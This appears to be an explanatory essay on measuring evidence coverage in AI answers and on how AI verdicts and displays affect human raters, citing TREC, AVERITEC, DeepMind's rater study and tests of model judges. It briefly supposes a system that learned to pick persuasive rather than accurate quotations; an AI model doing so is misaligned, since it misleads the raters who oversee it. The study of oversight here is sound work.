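*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of systems that search for documents and write an answer from them. Teams received 105 requests, each a few sentences long. One asked how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business. Twelve groups submitted 46 sets of search results, but the human assessors had time to judge only each group's three highest-priority submissions, for 22 of the requests. The best list of 100 passages contained about 24% of the passages known to be relevant.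 This doesn't mean that the searches were poor, because requests this broad can have hundreds of relevant passages, more than a list of 100 can hold.

Evaluators normally treat a passage that no system found as irrelevant. This makes recall look too high when the systems all miss the same relevant passages, for example because dense retrievers have difficulty with negation. Suppose the pooled searches find only two of the six null trials of compound K. An answer that cites one of those two then appears to cover half of the null trials, when it covers a sixth.

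Contradicting evidence can reduce coverage. Abrishamchian and colleagues added their edited documents to the collections and required searches to find support for both the original facts and their negations. The share of required facts covered by the top 20 results fell by an average of 14.5 percentage points for keyword search and about 18 points for dense retrievers. Some of this fall was unavoidable, because the same number of results had to cover nearly twice as many facts.

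The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of what both missed. If one search finds six relevant passages, another finds five, and three appear in both, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The searches found eight different passages between them, so they missed about two. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (2025) cites work by Bron and colleagues that uses a related formula, Chao's estimator, to decide when a search can stop.

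This calculation assumes that the searches' errors are independent. If both searches return only the four favourable trials and the two seller pages, the estimate is 6 × 6 / 6 = 6, and the evidence looks complete. A second search is therefore far more useful if it uses different methods and wording from the first.

### Lists of required facts

Citing every relevant passage is often unreasonable. The TREC answers were limited to 400 words, which left no room for hundreds of citations. An alternative is to list the facts a complete answer should contain, called nuggets, and check how many the answer includes. One nugget for the request about sport was that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial.

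TREC's language models extracted nuggets from the relevant documents, merged duplicates and marked each nugget as "vital" or "okay". Human assessors then edited the list and linked each nugget to a subtopic of the request. For a smaller group of submissions, they also judged by hand whether each answer supported each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score was the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supported. A subtopic counted as covered if the answer fully supported at least one of its nuggets.

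The best of the 20 submissions scored entirely by hand covered 39% of the vital nuggets and 70% of the subtopics, so it seems to have mentioned most subjects but left out much of what it should have said about them. When a language model did the matching with the same edited nuggets, that submission's vital score rose to 48%, so automatic coverage scores may be too high.

A nugget list omits any fact that appears only in documents the search missed. It can also fail to show how much evidence supports each side. "A trial found no benefit" would be a valid nugget for compound K, but an answer could satisfy it by citing one null trial out of six. A better list would require the answer to state that six trials found no benefit and four found one, and that the benefit in one of those four disappeared after the researchers counted the dropouts.

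### Sampling what a search rejected

The most direct way to look for missed evidence is to read some of the passages that a system rejected. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, a study of French court decisions that looked for passages in which a court applied an article of the Civil Code without naming it. A retriever matched passages with articles of similar meaning, which left 40,566 candidate pairs after filtering. OpenAI's o3 model, instructed to answer "no" when in doubt, accepted 4,206 pairs and rejected the other 36,360.

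Three legal experts then checked 100 of the rejected pairs and concluded that none was a real match. To see what this implies, let *m* be the share of all rejected pairs that are in fact relevant. If *m* were 10%, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain at least one relevant pair. In general, the chance that it contains none is

(1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰

The upper limit for *m* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

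*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a sample of 100 rejected items contains no relevant ones, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of all the rejected items are relevant. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000, again with no relevant items.

At the 3% limit, o3 would have missed about 1,090 of the 36,360 pairs. The experts confirmed only 450 of the 1,015 accepted pairs they examined, or 44%. If the same share held for all 4,206 accepted pairs, o3 found about 1,860 real matches. Its recall could then be as low as 1,860 / (1,860 + 1,090), or 63%, and still be consistent with the 3% limit. This calculation is rough because Floro and colleagues chose the 1,015 pairs to cover many different articles rather than at random.

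The sample of rejected pairs wasn't a simple random one either. It contained one pair for each of 100 articles, so the 3% limit is approximate if some articles have many more rejected pairs than others. The limit also covers only the pairs that o3 rejected. If the retriever never matched a passage with the right article, that pair was not among the 40,566 candidates and could not be sampled.

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding rare evidence. If the six null trials are somewhere in a collection of 30 million abstracts, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of including even one. It would make more sense to sample heavily from the passages that the search ranked just below its cutoff, and to add a smaller sample from the rest in case the ranking is wrong.

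### When to stop searching

Lawyers and medical reviewers have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers. In legal discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents, sometimes out of millions. In a systematic review, medical reviewers try to find every study on a question. Both groups use technology-assisted review, in which software ranks the documents and people read them from the top. The software usually updates the ranking based on their decisions as they read. They need a rule for when to stop reading.

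Most published stopping rules end the search at a target recall, according to *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026). Some use a statistical test to certify that the search has probably reached the target. In US discovery, the rules of civil procedure require a reasonable inquiry and a search in proportion to the case, so lawyers don't have to find every document. They often also run an elusion test, which samples the discarded documents.

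A recall target alone would not protect a rater from cherry-picking, because a search can meet the target with evidence from only one side. Setting a separate target for each stance would be safer.

Another approach is to stop when more reading is unlikely to change the conclusion. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* applies this to reviews of diagnostic tests, where a doctor may only need to know whether a test is accurate enough for a particular use. Its rules achieved results comparable to those of target-recall rules, but people had to examine substantially fewer documents. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also weighs the effort of reading against the harm of a wrong decision. For example, if the next passage takes one minute to read and has a 2% chance of correcting a wrong verdict, it is worth reading when a wrong verdict would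 be worse than losing 50 minutes of work.

These rules suit raters, who need the right verdict but not a complete bibliography. However, the rules depend heavily on the order of the search results. If a search returns the four favourable trials of compound K first, the conclusion will look stable before the reader reaches any null trials. A system should therefore search separately for opposing evidence before applying such a rule.

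AI agents that search on their own must also decide when to stop. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) tests them on requests such as finding every mRNA vaccine clinical trial that began in 2024. It treats deciding when to stop as a separate skill, and perhaps the most critical one, because an agent that finds nothing new can't be sure that nothing is left.

### Checking whether the evidence is sufficient

A different test is whether the evidence is enough to reach the right verdict, which doesn't require knowing the total number of relevant passages. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) built this test into a dataset of 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, one annotator wrote questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. A second annotator saw only the claim and those questions and answers, then chose a verdict too. If the two verdicts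 differed, new annotators repeated both steps. If they still differed, the researchers discarded the claim.

About a quarter of the claims in the final dataset needed a second round. People who have just researched a question evidently struggle to notice what their evidence leaves out, because they can fill the gaps from memory.

However, the check would not catch the cherry-picking of compound K. If the first annotator had found only the four favourable trials, both annotators would conclude that the compound works, and their agreement would make the evidence look sufficient. AVERITEC is partly protected against this because its annotators started from a finished fact-check, whose author had usually looked for evidence on both sides. An AI answering a new question has no such fact-check to start from. AVERITEC also has a verdict for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which applied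 to between 6% and 8% of claims.

If a dataset includes reference evidence, software can compare a system's evidence with it. The original AVERITEC score pairs each reference item with at most one retrieved item, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity in wording, and divides that total by the number of reference items. This works badly when different facts serve the same purpose. For one claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, one piece of evidence gives the country's rank in Africa and another gives the litres consumed per person. Both can help settle the claim, but they share few words.

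Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, therefore used a language model to split both sets of evidence into separate facts. The model checks what share of the retrieved facts the reference supports (precision) and what share of the reference facts the retrieved evidence supports (recall). A second model estimates how strongly the retrieved evidence points to the correct verdict. The final score gives equal weight to both parts:

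score = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × probability of the correct verdict

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The verdict part of the score helps detect cherry-picking. Of the two answers about compound K, one cites six supporting passages and the other cites three on each side. Both have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Suppose the correct verdict is "conflicting evidence", and the second model gives it a probability of 0.1 after reading the one-sided evidence and 0.8 after reading the balanced evidence. The one-sided answer then scores 0.38 and the balanced one 0.73.

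Ev2R tracks human ratings of coverage better than the original AVERITEC score does, but still only weakly. On 278 examples from AVERITEC, its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.32 with GPT-4o, compared with almost zero for the original score. The verdict model alone did about as well (0.34). Human raters disagreed considerably, with a standard deviation of 1.1 on a five-point scale, which limits how closely any automatic score could match them.

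### How much current research agents cover

Recent tests of AI research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, find large omissions.

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven agents could find the literature on the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of language model research. Each survey cited an average of 53 papers that the researchers counted as essential. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of them, and the worst found 3.2%. In a later test of three newer agents, the highest recall was 25.1%, but the agents achieved this mainly by listing more papers, and their precision fell.

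*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reports contained the right facts, whichever documents the agents used. The researchers built trees of linked Wikipedia topics and turned each link into a fact that a report might cover. Each of the 144 tasks had about 306 such facts, which the agents never saw. One score measures how many research directions a report covers, and another measures how far it follows each one. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, so a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on the other.

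| Test | What a complete answer should contain | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| TREC 2025, judged by hand | Vital facts from relevant documents | 39% |
| TaxoBench, including newer agents | Papers cited in an expert survey | 25% |
| DRBench Pro | Facts from linked Wikipedia topics | 57% |

Claude Opus 5 had the best score on DRBench Pro, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51%. These percentages can't be used to rank the tests by difficulty, because each test defines completeness differently. They probably also overstate how much important material the systems omit, since a survey's author chooses among many suitable papers and a useful report on a Wikipedia topic doesn't need 306 particular facts.

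But the main scores could also understate the danger of cherry-picking, since they don't separate supporting evidence from opposing evidence. The TREC medical task covered earlier scored contradictions separately, and even its leading systems missed most of them. An agent with good overall coverage could likewise miss most of the evidence against a claim.

A low score also doesn't show whether the agent failed to find a passage or found it and left it out. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) has a good design for separating these faults. It uses 63 research papers as tasks and the papers in their reference lists as the required evidence, an average of 17.7 per task. All of the required papers are in a fixed collection of 1,062 documents, so if an answer omits one, either the search didn't return it or the agent chose not to cite it. For compound K, better queries about null results would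 address a search failure, while training the model to use those results would address their omission from the answer.

### Citation dumping and repeated evidence

The easiest way to satisfy a coverage requirement is to cite everything, which evaluators call citation dumping. An answer about compound K that cited 200 passages, including the twelve relevant ones, would have perfect recall for both stances but only 6% precision. A rater would have to search a long list for the null trials.

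Recall by itself doesn't discourage the practice. When Akhtar and colleagues added irrelevant material to evidence, Ev2R's precision fell by 28.7% and its recall by only 2.2%. Schlichtkrull and colleagues didn't score precision, because they didn't want to penalise a system for asking useful extra questions. Instead, they limited each system to ten questions and answers per claim. A limit is simple, but it has to suit the claim, since ten citations would cover all ten trials of compound K but not every trial of a treatment with forty.

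Dumping doesn't lower precision if every passage is relevant. Suppose the compound K seller publishes 50 more pages with the same claim, so that 52 of the 62 relevant passages come from the seller. An answer that cites only those 52 has an evidence recall of 84% and a precision of 100%, while one that cites only the ten trials has a recall of 16%. Someone who wants to mislead raters could therefore change what counts as complete coverage by publishing many copies of a claim.

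Evaluators can reduce this problem by counting copies as one piece of evidence. *AuthTrace* (2026) treats a required item as covered if the system supplies any passage with the same key information, even if that passage is longer, shorter or worded differently. One score that Abrishamchian and colleagues used gives full credit to the first document that supports a fact, half to the second, a quarter to the third, and so on.

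These methods can give too little credit when separate studies reach the same conclusion. The six null trials of compound K had roughly the same result, but each one is new evidence. If credit halves with each additional trial, all six would be worth 1.97, less than two passages supporting different facts. The system should merge reports of the same trial and keep different trials separate, for instance by checking trial registration numbers, because similar wording is a poor guide to whether two passages describe the same patients.

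### Disputes over relevance

Evidence recall depends on someone deciding what is relevant, and experts can disagree. In the French court study, two legal experts judged all 1,015 accepted pairs and agreed on only 66.6% of them. One marked 508 pairs as real matches and the other marked 681, with 425 marked by both. A system that found exactly those 425 would have 84% recall by the first expert's standard and 62% by the second's.

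Disagreement would probably be lower on ordinary material, because Floro and colleagues deliberately collected pairs that were hard to judge. But medical evidence has unclear cases too. For example, a trial of compound K in children might or might not be relevant to a claim that doesn't mention age. If there were five such trials, all with null results, including them would nearly double the number of opposing passages.

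A third expert settled the disputes in the court study and rejected 92.6% of the disputed pairs. This method produces a single list of relevant passages but hides how uncertain the list is. Evaluators could instead report recall twice, once for the passages that every judge considers relevant and once for those that at least one judge does. If an answer scores well on the first list and badly on the second, a rater would know that the passages it omits are mostly debatable.

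### Claims that something does not exist

A coverage requirement is hardest to apply to claims about absence, such as "No trial of compound K has lasted more than a month". There may be no passage that states this. A counterexample would disprove the claim, but if the claim is true, there are none to cite, so recall is undefined.

In AVERITEC, annotators could mark a question as unanswerable when they found no evidence, and they did so for 4% of questions. Using this label is more honest than citing a loosely related page, but a rater can't tell from it how thoroughly the annotator searched.

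A system can sometimes use a complete list in place of the missing passage. For the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, coverage would be the share of presidents whose careers the answer documents. For compound K, the list could be a register of clinical trials, which may include trials with unpublished results. If the register lists eleven trials and the answer accounts for ten, the rater knows that one is missing.

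## When more material lowers a rater's accuracy

An answer that satisfied a coverage requirement would give the rater all twelve passages about compound K to read. A developer might also add neighbouring sentences, source scores and an AI's opinion of the answer. Any of these can help, but past some point adding more material may cause evidence overload, which is a fall in the rater's accuracy.

More material can lower a rater's accuracy in two ways. The rater may miss the passage that settles the question because there is too much else to read, or may be steered to the wrong answer by an added verdict or argument. Halving the amount of material on the screen would help with the first problem, but a single word such as "accurate" is enough to steer someone.

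Measuring accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers helps distinguish these causes. A rater who misses decisive passages should do worse on both, since some of those passages would have confirmed right answers and others would have refuted wrong ones. A rater who follows the AI's verdict does better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong, as happened when Si and colleagues added GPT-3.5's explanation to ten retrieved passages. But a tired rater may produce the same pattern by accepting any answer they haven't refuted.

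### How a decisive passage goes unread

The chance that a rater reads the decisive passage is the chance that the display includes it, multiplied by the chance that the rater reads it if it is there. Suppose a rater has time to read five passages and picks them at random from the display. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Passages shown | Chance that the decisive one is included | Chance of reading it if included | Overall chance of reading it |
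|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The best display here shows as many passages as the rater can read. Showing twenty passages instead of five makes the decisive one more likely to be on the screen, but makes the rater less than a third as likely to read it.

The chance of including useful evidence levels off as passages are added, because a good search puts the most useful ones first. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had people check the reasoning steps in AI answers against Wikipedia paragraphs. Annotators read at most three paragraphs per step and stopped at the first that fully supported or contradicted the step. The researchers set the limit at three partly to save money and partly because further paragraphs rarely added support.

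That stopping rule works for facts that one paragraph can settle, such as the population of Texas, but not for compound K, where the trial results conflict.

The model's weakest assumption is that raters choose which passages to read at random. If the search ranks passages well and the rater starts at the top, the first five passages are the same whether the display holds five or twenty, and the overall chance of reading the decisive passage stays at 0.75. A rater who skims the titles and picks well could do better. For twenty passages to beat five, the rater would have to find the decisive passage in more than 83% of the displays that include it (0.75 / 0.90), compared with 25% for random reading.

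Grether and Wilde (1984), in *Consumer Choice and Information*, found that people making choices were good at screening out irrelevant information. The quality of their choices depended more on how many features mattered to them than on how many the researchers described. The study also found weak evidence of overload when many features mattered and people had information on all of them.

If the same is true of raters, a dozen irrelevant passages might lower their accuracy less than a dozen relevant ones. That is a problem for a coverage requirement, which adds relevant passages. Screening also works only if raters can tell at a glance which passage is important. A rater skimming for "compound K" or "colds" would miss the sentence about dropouts.

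### What research on overload has found

Much of the evidence on information overload comes from accounting studies that ask people to use financial indicators to predict outcomes such as bankruptcy. The usual theory, which psychologists proposed in the 1960s, is that people combine more information as the supply grows, up to a peak, and then combine less.

Chewning and Harrell (1990), in *The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels*, gave people up to eight indicators of a company's financial health. According to a review by Hartmann and Weißenberger (2023), *Information overload research in accounting*, some participants used more indicators each time they received more, but others used significantly fewer when the number rose from six to eight. This second group didn't notice that they were using fewer, and their judgments also became less consistent.

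This is weaker evidence of overload than it first appears. Chewning and Harrell sorted participants into the two groups by how many indicators each person used, so some of the apparent decline may be chance. They also didn't measure accuracy, because the companies in their study were invented and had no real outcomes to predict. They invented the companies because they needed indicators that were unrelated to each other to work out statistically which ones a person relied on, and real companies' indicators are related.

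Results are mixed in studies that measured accuracy. Hartmann and Weißenberger list 17 results on how extra information affects accuracy, not counting those where the extra information only split totals into their parts. Accuracy fell in five, rose and then fell in three, stayed about the same in six and rose in three. Three of the 17 results come from one study, which tested relevant, redundant and irrelevant information separately. In one of the experiments where accuracy rose and then fell, the smallest set of information was not enough to find the best solution, so the initial rise was a result of the task's design.

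Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that accuracy tends to fall once the amount of information passes a threshold. Hwang, Lin and Lin's meta-analysis, *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, gives firmer support, combining 31 experiments on predicting bankruptcy and finding that decisions got worse with both new kinds of information and more of the same kind. But the experiments on redundant information, the closest match to five news stories about one trial, are inconclusive. Accuracy rose in one, fell in another and didn't change in a third.

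These accounting tasks also differ from checking a quotation, where a rater often needs to find just one sentence. Each financial indicator gives a little information about whether a company will fail, and the hard part is weighing them all together. Weighing ten trials of compound K is more like the accounting tasks, so I expect their results to carry over best there.

Raters may not realize they are overloaded. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp had people read a case study in four parts and answer questions about it. They grew more confident with each part, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident.

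Extra information doesn't always raise confidence, though, and most of the accounting studies found that it had no effect. But in both sets of results, confidence didn't fall when it should have. In one accounting experiment, people reported feeling more overloaded when they went from too little information to the right amount, but not significantly more when they went from the right amount to too much. A developer therefore can't find the best display length by asking raters how they feel about it, and has to measure their accuracy on items with known answers.

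### Ten displays for the same sentences

It is easier to show that extra material can steer raters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared many combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority view served as the correct answer. Ordinary raters recruited online then judged the same sentences and could search the web.

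The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a now dated model. It divides a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, copies out the most relevant quotations, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. A check confirms that the quotations match the search results word for word. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with that verdict, so 24 out of 30 would give 0.80.

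The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual raters judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. A developer would most want a person's judgment on these sentences, so the main comparison of displays uses them.

Nine groups of raters saw some form of help from the fact-checker, and a tenth saw none. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody belonged to more than one. Warnings that the AI's material might be misleading appeared in several places. The table shows raters' accuracy with five of the ten displays.

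| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated) |
| Two full AI reports arguing opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

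The paper gives two accuracy figures for raters with no help, 69.3% in the caption to its main chart and 67.3% in its appendix. The lower figure is probably correct, because it fits the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts: 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 is about 67.4. The 45% comes from the same calculation in reverse.

Search results with quotations were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy compared with no help (*p* = 0.023). Adding reasoning, verdicts or confidence scores did not significantly improve accuracy over no help. However, the researchers compared nine displays with no help, and a *p*-value of 0.023 would not pass a strict correction for that many comparisons. Quotations also significantly outperformed only two of the other displays, the debate and a verdict shown with a confidence score.

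The harm from verdicts is much clearer. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its quotations, reasoning and verdicts did far worse than raters with no help (*p* < 0.001), and adding the confidence score didn't prevent this. When the AI was right, raters were most accurate with these same two displays, scoring 86% without the confidence score and 84% with it. This pattern is expected if the AI steered raters towards its own answers. If the volume of material had been the main problem, accuracy should have fallen whether the AI was right or wrong.

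Even a short display can sway raters. Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI got wrong (*p* = 0.042), though this result is weaker. Accuracy on those sentences was also lower than without help when raters saw the verdict alone, or quotations and reasoning without a verdict, but these differences were not significant.

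The amount of text may explain why raw search results didn't help. Raters spent longer on them than on any other display, yet were hardly more accurate than with no help. The group with quotations also saw the search results, so its display held more text, but the fact-checker had already picked out the useful parts. Accuracy was almost five points higher than with search results alone, as the model of unread passages would predict if raters read the quotations first, though the difference could also be chance (*p* = 0.11).

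### A debate that raters may have ignored

The debate display put two full reports side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Raters who saw a single report over-relied on it, but those who saw two opposing reports did not. However, the raters who saw both reports gained nothing when the AI's main verdict was right, and their overall accuracy was slightly, but not significantly, lower than that of raters with no help.

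Raters may have ignored the reports. The debates had twice as much text as the next longest display, the fact-checker had no training in arguing both sides, and there were no rebuttals. The result is a good reason to be cautious about showing two long AI reports side by side, but it is a poor test of debate between skilled opponents with a length limit.

### Sending uncertain sentences to people

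Jain and colleagues also used the confidence score to decide who should judge each sentence. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used a majority vote of raters. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate on all 1,918 sentences. Combining it with unaided raters in this way raised accuracy to 89.3%, and combining it with a separate round of raters who saw search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

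The 280 uncertain sentences make up 14.6% of the set. On these, a majority vote of raters with quotations was right 84.5% of the time, 24 points more than the AI, which raises overall accuracy by about 3.5 points (14.6% of 24). Most of the AI's other verdicts were already right, so raters had less room to improve on them. Voting mattered at least as much as the display, since the same raters were right only 75.1% of the time individually.

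The last two points of improvement, from 89.3% to 91.3%, may be partly due to practice. The unaided raters came from the first round of the study, while the round with quotations was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters had already done the task. In a later round, practised raters with no help reached 90.3% under the same routing rule, which suggests that practice could account for about half of the improvement. Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it.

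Routing by confidence would not have caught the problem with compound K. If the fact-checker's searches kept returning the four favourable trials, nearly all of its runs would produce the same verdict, that the compound works. Its confidence would be high, so the sentence would not go to a person for review.

### When practice removed the benefit

Raters had become better at the task by that later round. Without help, individual raters judged 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, their accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3% for the unaided group in the comparison of displays.

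Quotations no longer made a significant difference to these raters. The full display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores significantly lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI's own accuracy on those sentences was still 60.5%, so following it reduced accuracy more for better raters.

In a separate test, raters received double pay if they judged at least 80% of their sentences correctly. The bonus didn't raise overall accuracy on the 280 sentences or stop the full display from misleading people when the AI was wrong. It did raise the accuracy of unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%, so the extra effort seems to have helped only when raters had no verdict to follow.

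A project that adopts quotations because they helped new raters should therefore test the quotations again a few months later. The full display might still suit easier material. It would beat quotations once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, if the accuracies in the table stayed the same. But in that range raters gain mainly by copying the AI, and a developer could get the AI's verdict without paying them.

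### Checking as a matter of cost and benefit

One explanation for over-reliance is that people trust machines too readily or are bad at careful thinking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people decide, often without being aware of it, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. On this view, a rater checks when

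chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × value of avoiding the error > cost of the check

One set of studies had people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, an explanation didn't reduce over-reliance any more than the AI's answer alone, because checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze. In harder mazes, explanations did reduce it. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more, and so did a larger reward for correct answers. In a final study, people placed a higher money value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for hard mazes.

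This fits the DeepMind results fairly well. When raters see quotations but no verdict, reading the quotations is one of the quickest ways to reach an answer. When they also see a verdict, copying it is quicker. Routing also affects whether checking is worthwhile. The AI was wrong on 12% of all the sentences but almost 40% of the uncertain ones, so a check on an uncertain sentence is about three times as likely to be worthwhile, provided the raters know the case is difficult.

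The effect of the bonus is harder to reconcile with the theory, since it reduced over-reliance in the maze study but not in the DeepMind one. This may be because a person can be certain of having found the way out of a maze, while someone checking a fact on the web may put in more effort and still not find a decisive source. A larger reward would then do less to reduce over-reliance.

Misleading quotations raise a more serious problem, because the quick check and the useful check can be different. A rater can compare the compound K quotation with the claim in a few seconds and see that they match. Finding the dropouts means reading further in the trial report, which takes longer and seems pointless to a rater who has just confirmed the claim. Making evidence easier to check protects raters only if the easy check exposes the fault.

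### Changing the display

The simplest remedy for too much material is to put the most useful passages first. For a disputed claim, the display could alternate between supporting and opposing passages, so that a rater who stopped after five would have seen at least two from each side. There is little evidence on the effect of order, and none of the accounting studies that Hartmann and Weißenberger reviewed tested it.

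Showing raters the evidence before the conclusion might also reduce steering. In the DeepMind study's example of the full display, the reasoning and verdict appear above the quotations. Jain and colleagues didn't test the reverse order.

Highlighting lets a rater find the important words in a long passage without losing the context around them. The fact-checker's list of quotations helped in a similar way, by extracting the useful parts of the search results. But whoever chooses the highlights also influences what the rater skips. If an AI highlighted a sentence saying that patients on compound K recovered sooner, but not the correction in the next sentence, the rater would be more likely to miss the correction. Showing quotations without a verdict has the same weakness. It worked for Jain and colleagues, whose fact-checker was trained to find reputable evidence, but it might not work with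 a system that had learned to pick persuasive quotations.

Expandable sections keep the first view short. In an accounting experiment that Hartmann and Weißenberger describe, investors who could click through to the details behind a company's earnings relied less on the headline figure. Putting the details in footnotes had no such effect. Investors reported less mental effort with the clickable version when the details were useful, and more when they weren't.

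That is encouraging for long trial reports, but some raters won't open a folded section, so decisive passages and corrections should stay visible. Supporting detail and any verdict from the AI can be folded. Readers in Irons and colleagues' study coped well with whole articles, so the visible text need not be limited to a sentence or two.

Another way to reduce the load is to give each rater less to do. Jacovi and colleagues split their annotation into two tasks, often done by different people. One was to judge whether the reasoning was logical, assuming the facts were true, and the other was to judge whether the facts matched the source. The researchers thought the two kinds of judgment interfered with each other. They didn't measure accuracy without the split, and agreement between annotators was still only moderate, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. For compound K, one rater could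 check whether each trial report supports the sentence quoted from it, and another could weigh the ten results.

The remedy aimed most directly at steering is to make raters commit to an answer before they see the AI's verdict. Researchers call such interventions cognitive forcing functions, and another example is making people wait before the AI's explanation appears. In earlier research that Vasconcelos and colleagues summarize, these measures reduced reliance on both wrong and correct AI advice. People did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a developer who chose a design based on raters' feedback might well choose a bad one.

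None of the ten DeepMind displays required raters to give a first answer, so the remedy is untested on that task. It would probably work best with the display that did well there. The rater would read the search results and quotations, record a verdict, and only then see the AI's conclusion and reasoning. If the AI had flagged the dropouts in the compound K trial, the rater could still correct the first answer.

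The interface should save the rater's answers from before and after seeing the AI's verdict. The verdict can't influence the first answer, though the AI's choice of quotations still can. On items with known answers, a developer could compare how often raters switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right to see whether showing the verdict does more harm than good.

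## When the evaluator is a language model

Developers often replace the human rater with a model judge, a language model that gives the verdict itself. A model judge costs less and can read far more. A human rater with time for five passages would miss much of the evidence on compound K, while a model can read all twelve passages and the full trial reports at once, so unread passages should matter less. But text in a model's input doesn't necessarily affect its verdict, and experiments on people can't show whether it does.

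### One-sided verdicts on two-sided evidence

*Cherry-pick Override* tested model judges on 285 claims from AVeriTeC, including 150 labelled as having conflicting evidence. The judges could answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting". They received the evidence collected by the dataset's annotators and did no searching, so a search that missed the other side could not explain a one-sided verdict.

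The instructions strongly encouraged the verdict "conflicting". They listed four situations that called for it, including cherry-picking, told the judge not to reduce such a case to "refutes", and gave three worked examples, all with the answer "conflicting". Four recent models still gave a one-sided verdict on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims.

| Judge | One-sided verdicts, full instructions | Verdicts named but barely explained | After listing the evidence | Of those, opposing evidence on the judge's own list |
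|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

A developer who only adds a "conflicting" option to a judge's instructions should expect results closer to the second column, where about six in ten conflicting claims got a one-sided verdict. An intermediate version of the instructions kept the definition of "conflicting" and the ban on reducing it to "refutes", but dropped the four situations and the examples. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well with this version as with the full one. The two models with downloadable weights did much worse (62% for gpt-oss-120b and 47% for Mistral Small 4).

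The ranking of the models is too unreliable to use for choosing a judge. In a second test, which combined supporting and refuting sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles, gpt-oss-120b went from the worst of the four models to the best, with 24% of its verdicts one-sided. Some of the conflicts between versions are probably just updates, where the later version is right. When a second hosting company ran gpt-oss-120b with the same instructions and claims, 22% of the verdicts changed.

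The percentages also depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and too many claims may be labelled "conflicting". For the claim "face masks cause hypoxia", the evidence refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. The dataset counts this as an error, though many careful readers would give the same answer. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims under written rules, and there was no claim that both considered a conflict a judge should preserve. The test shows that models often fail to give a verdict their instructions tell them to use, but the true rate of harmful one-sided verdicts could be lower than the percentages suggest.

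### Evidence listed and then overruled

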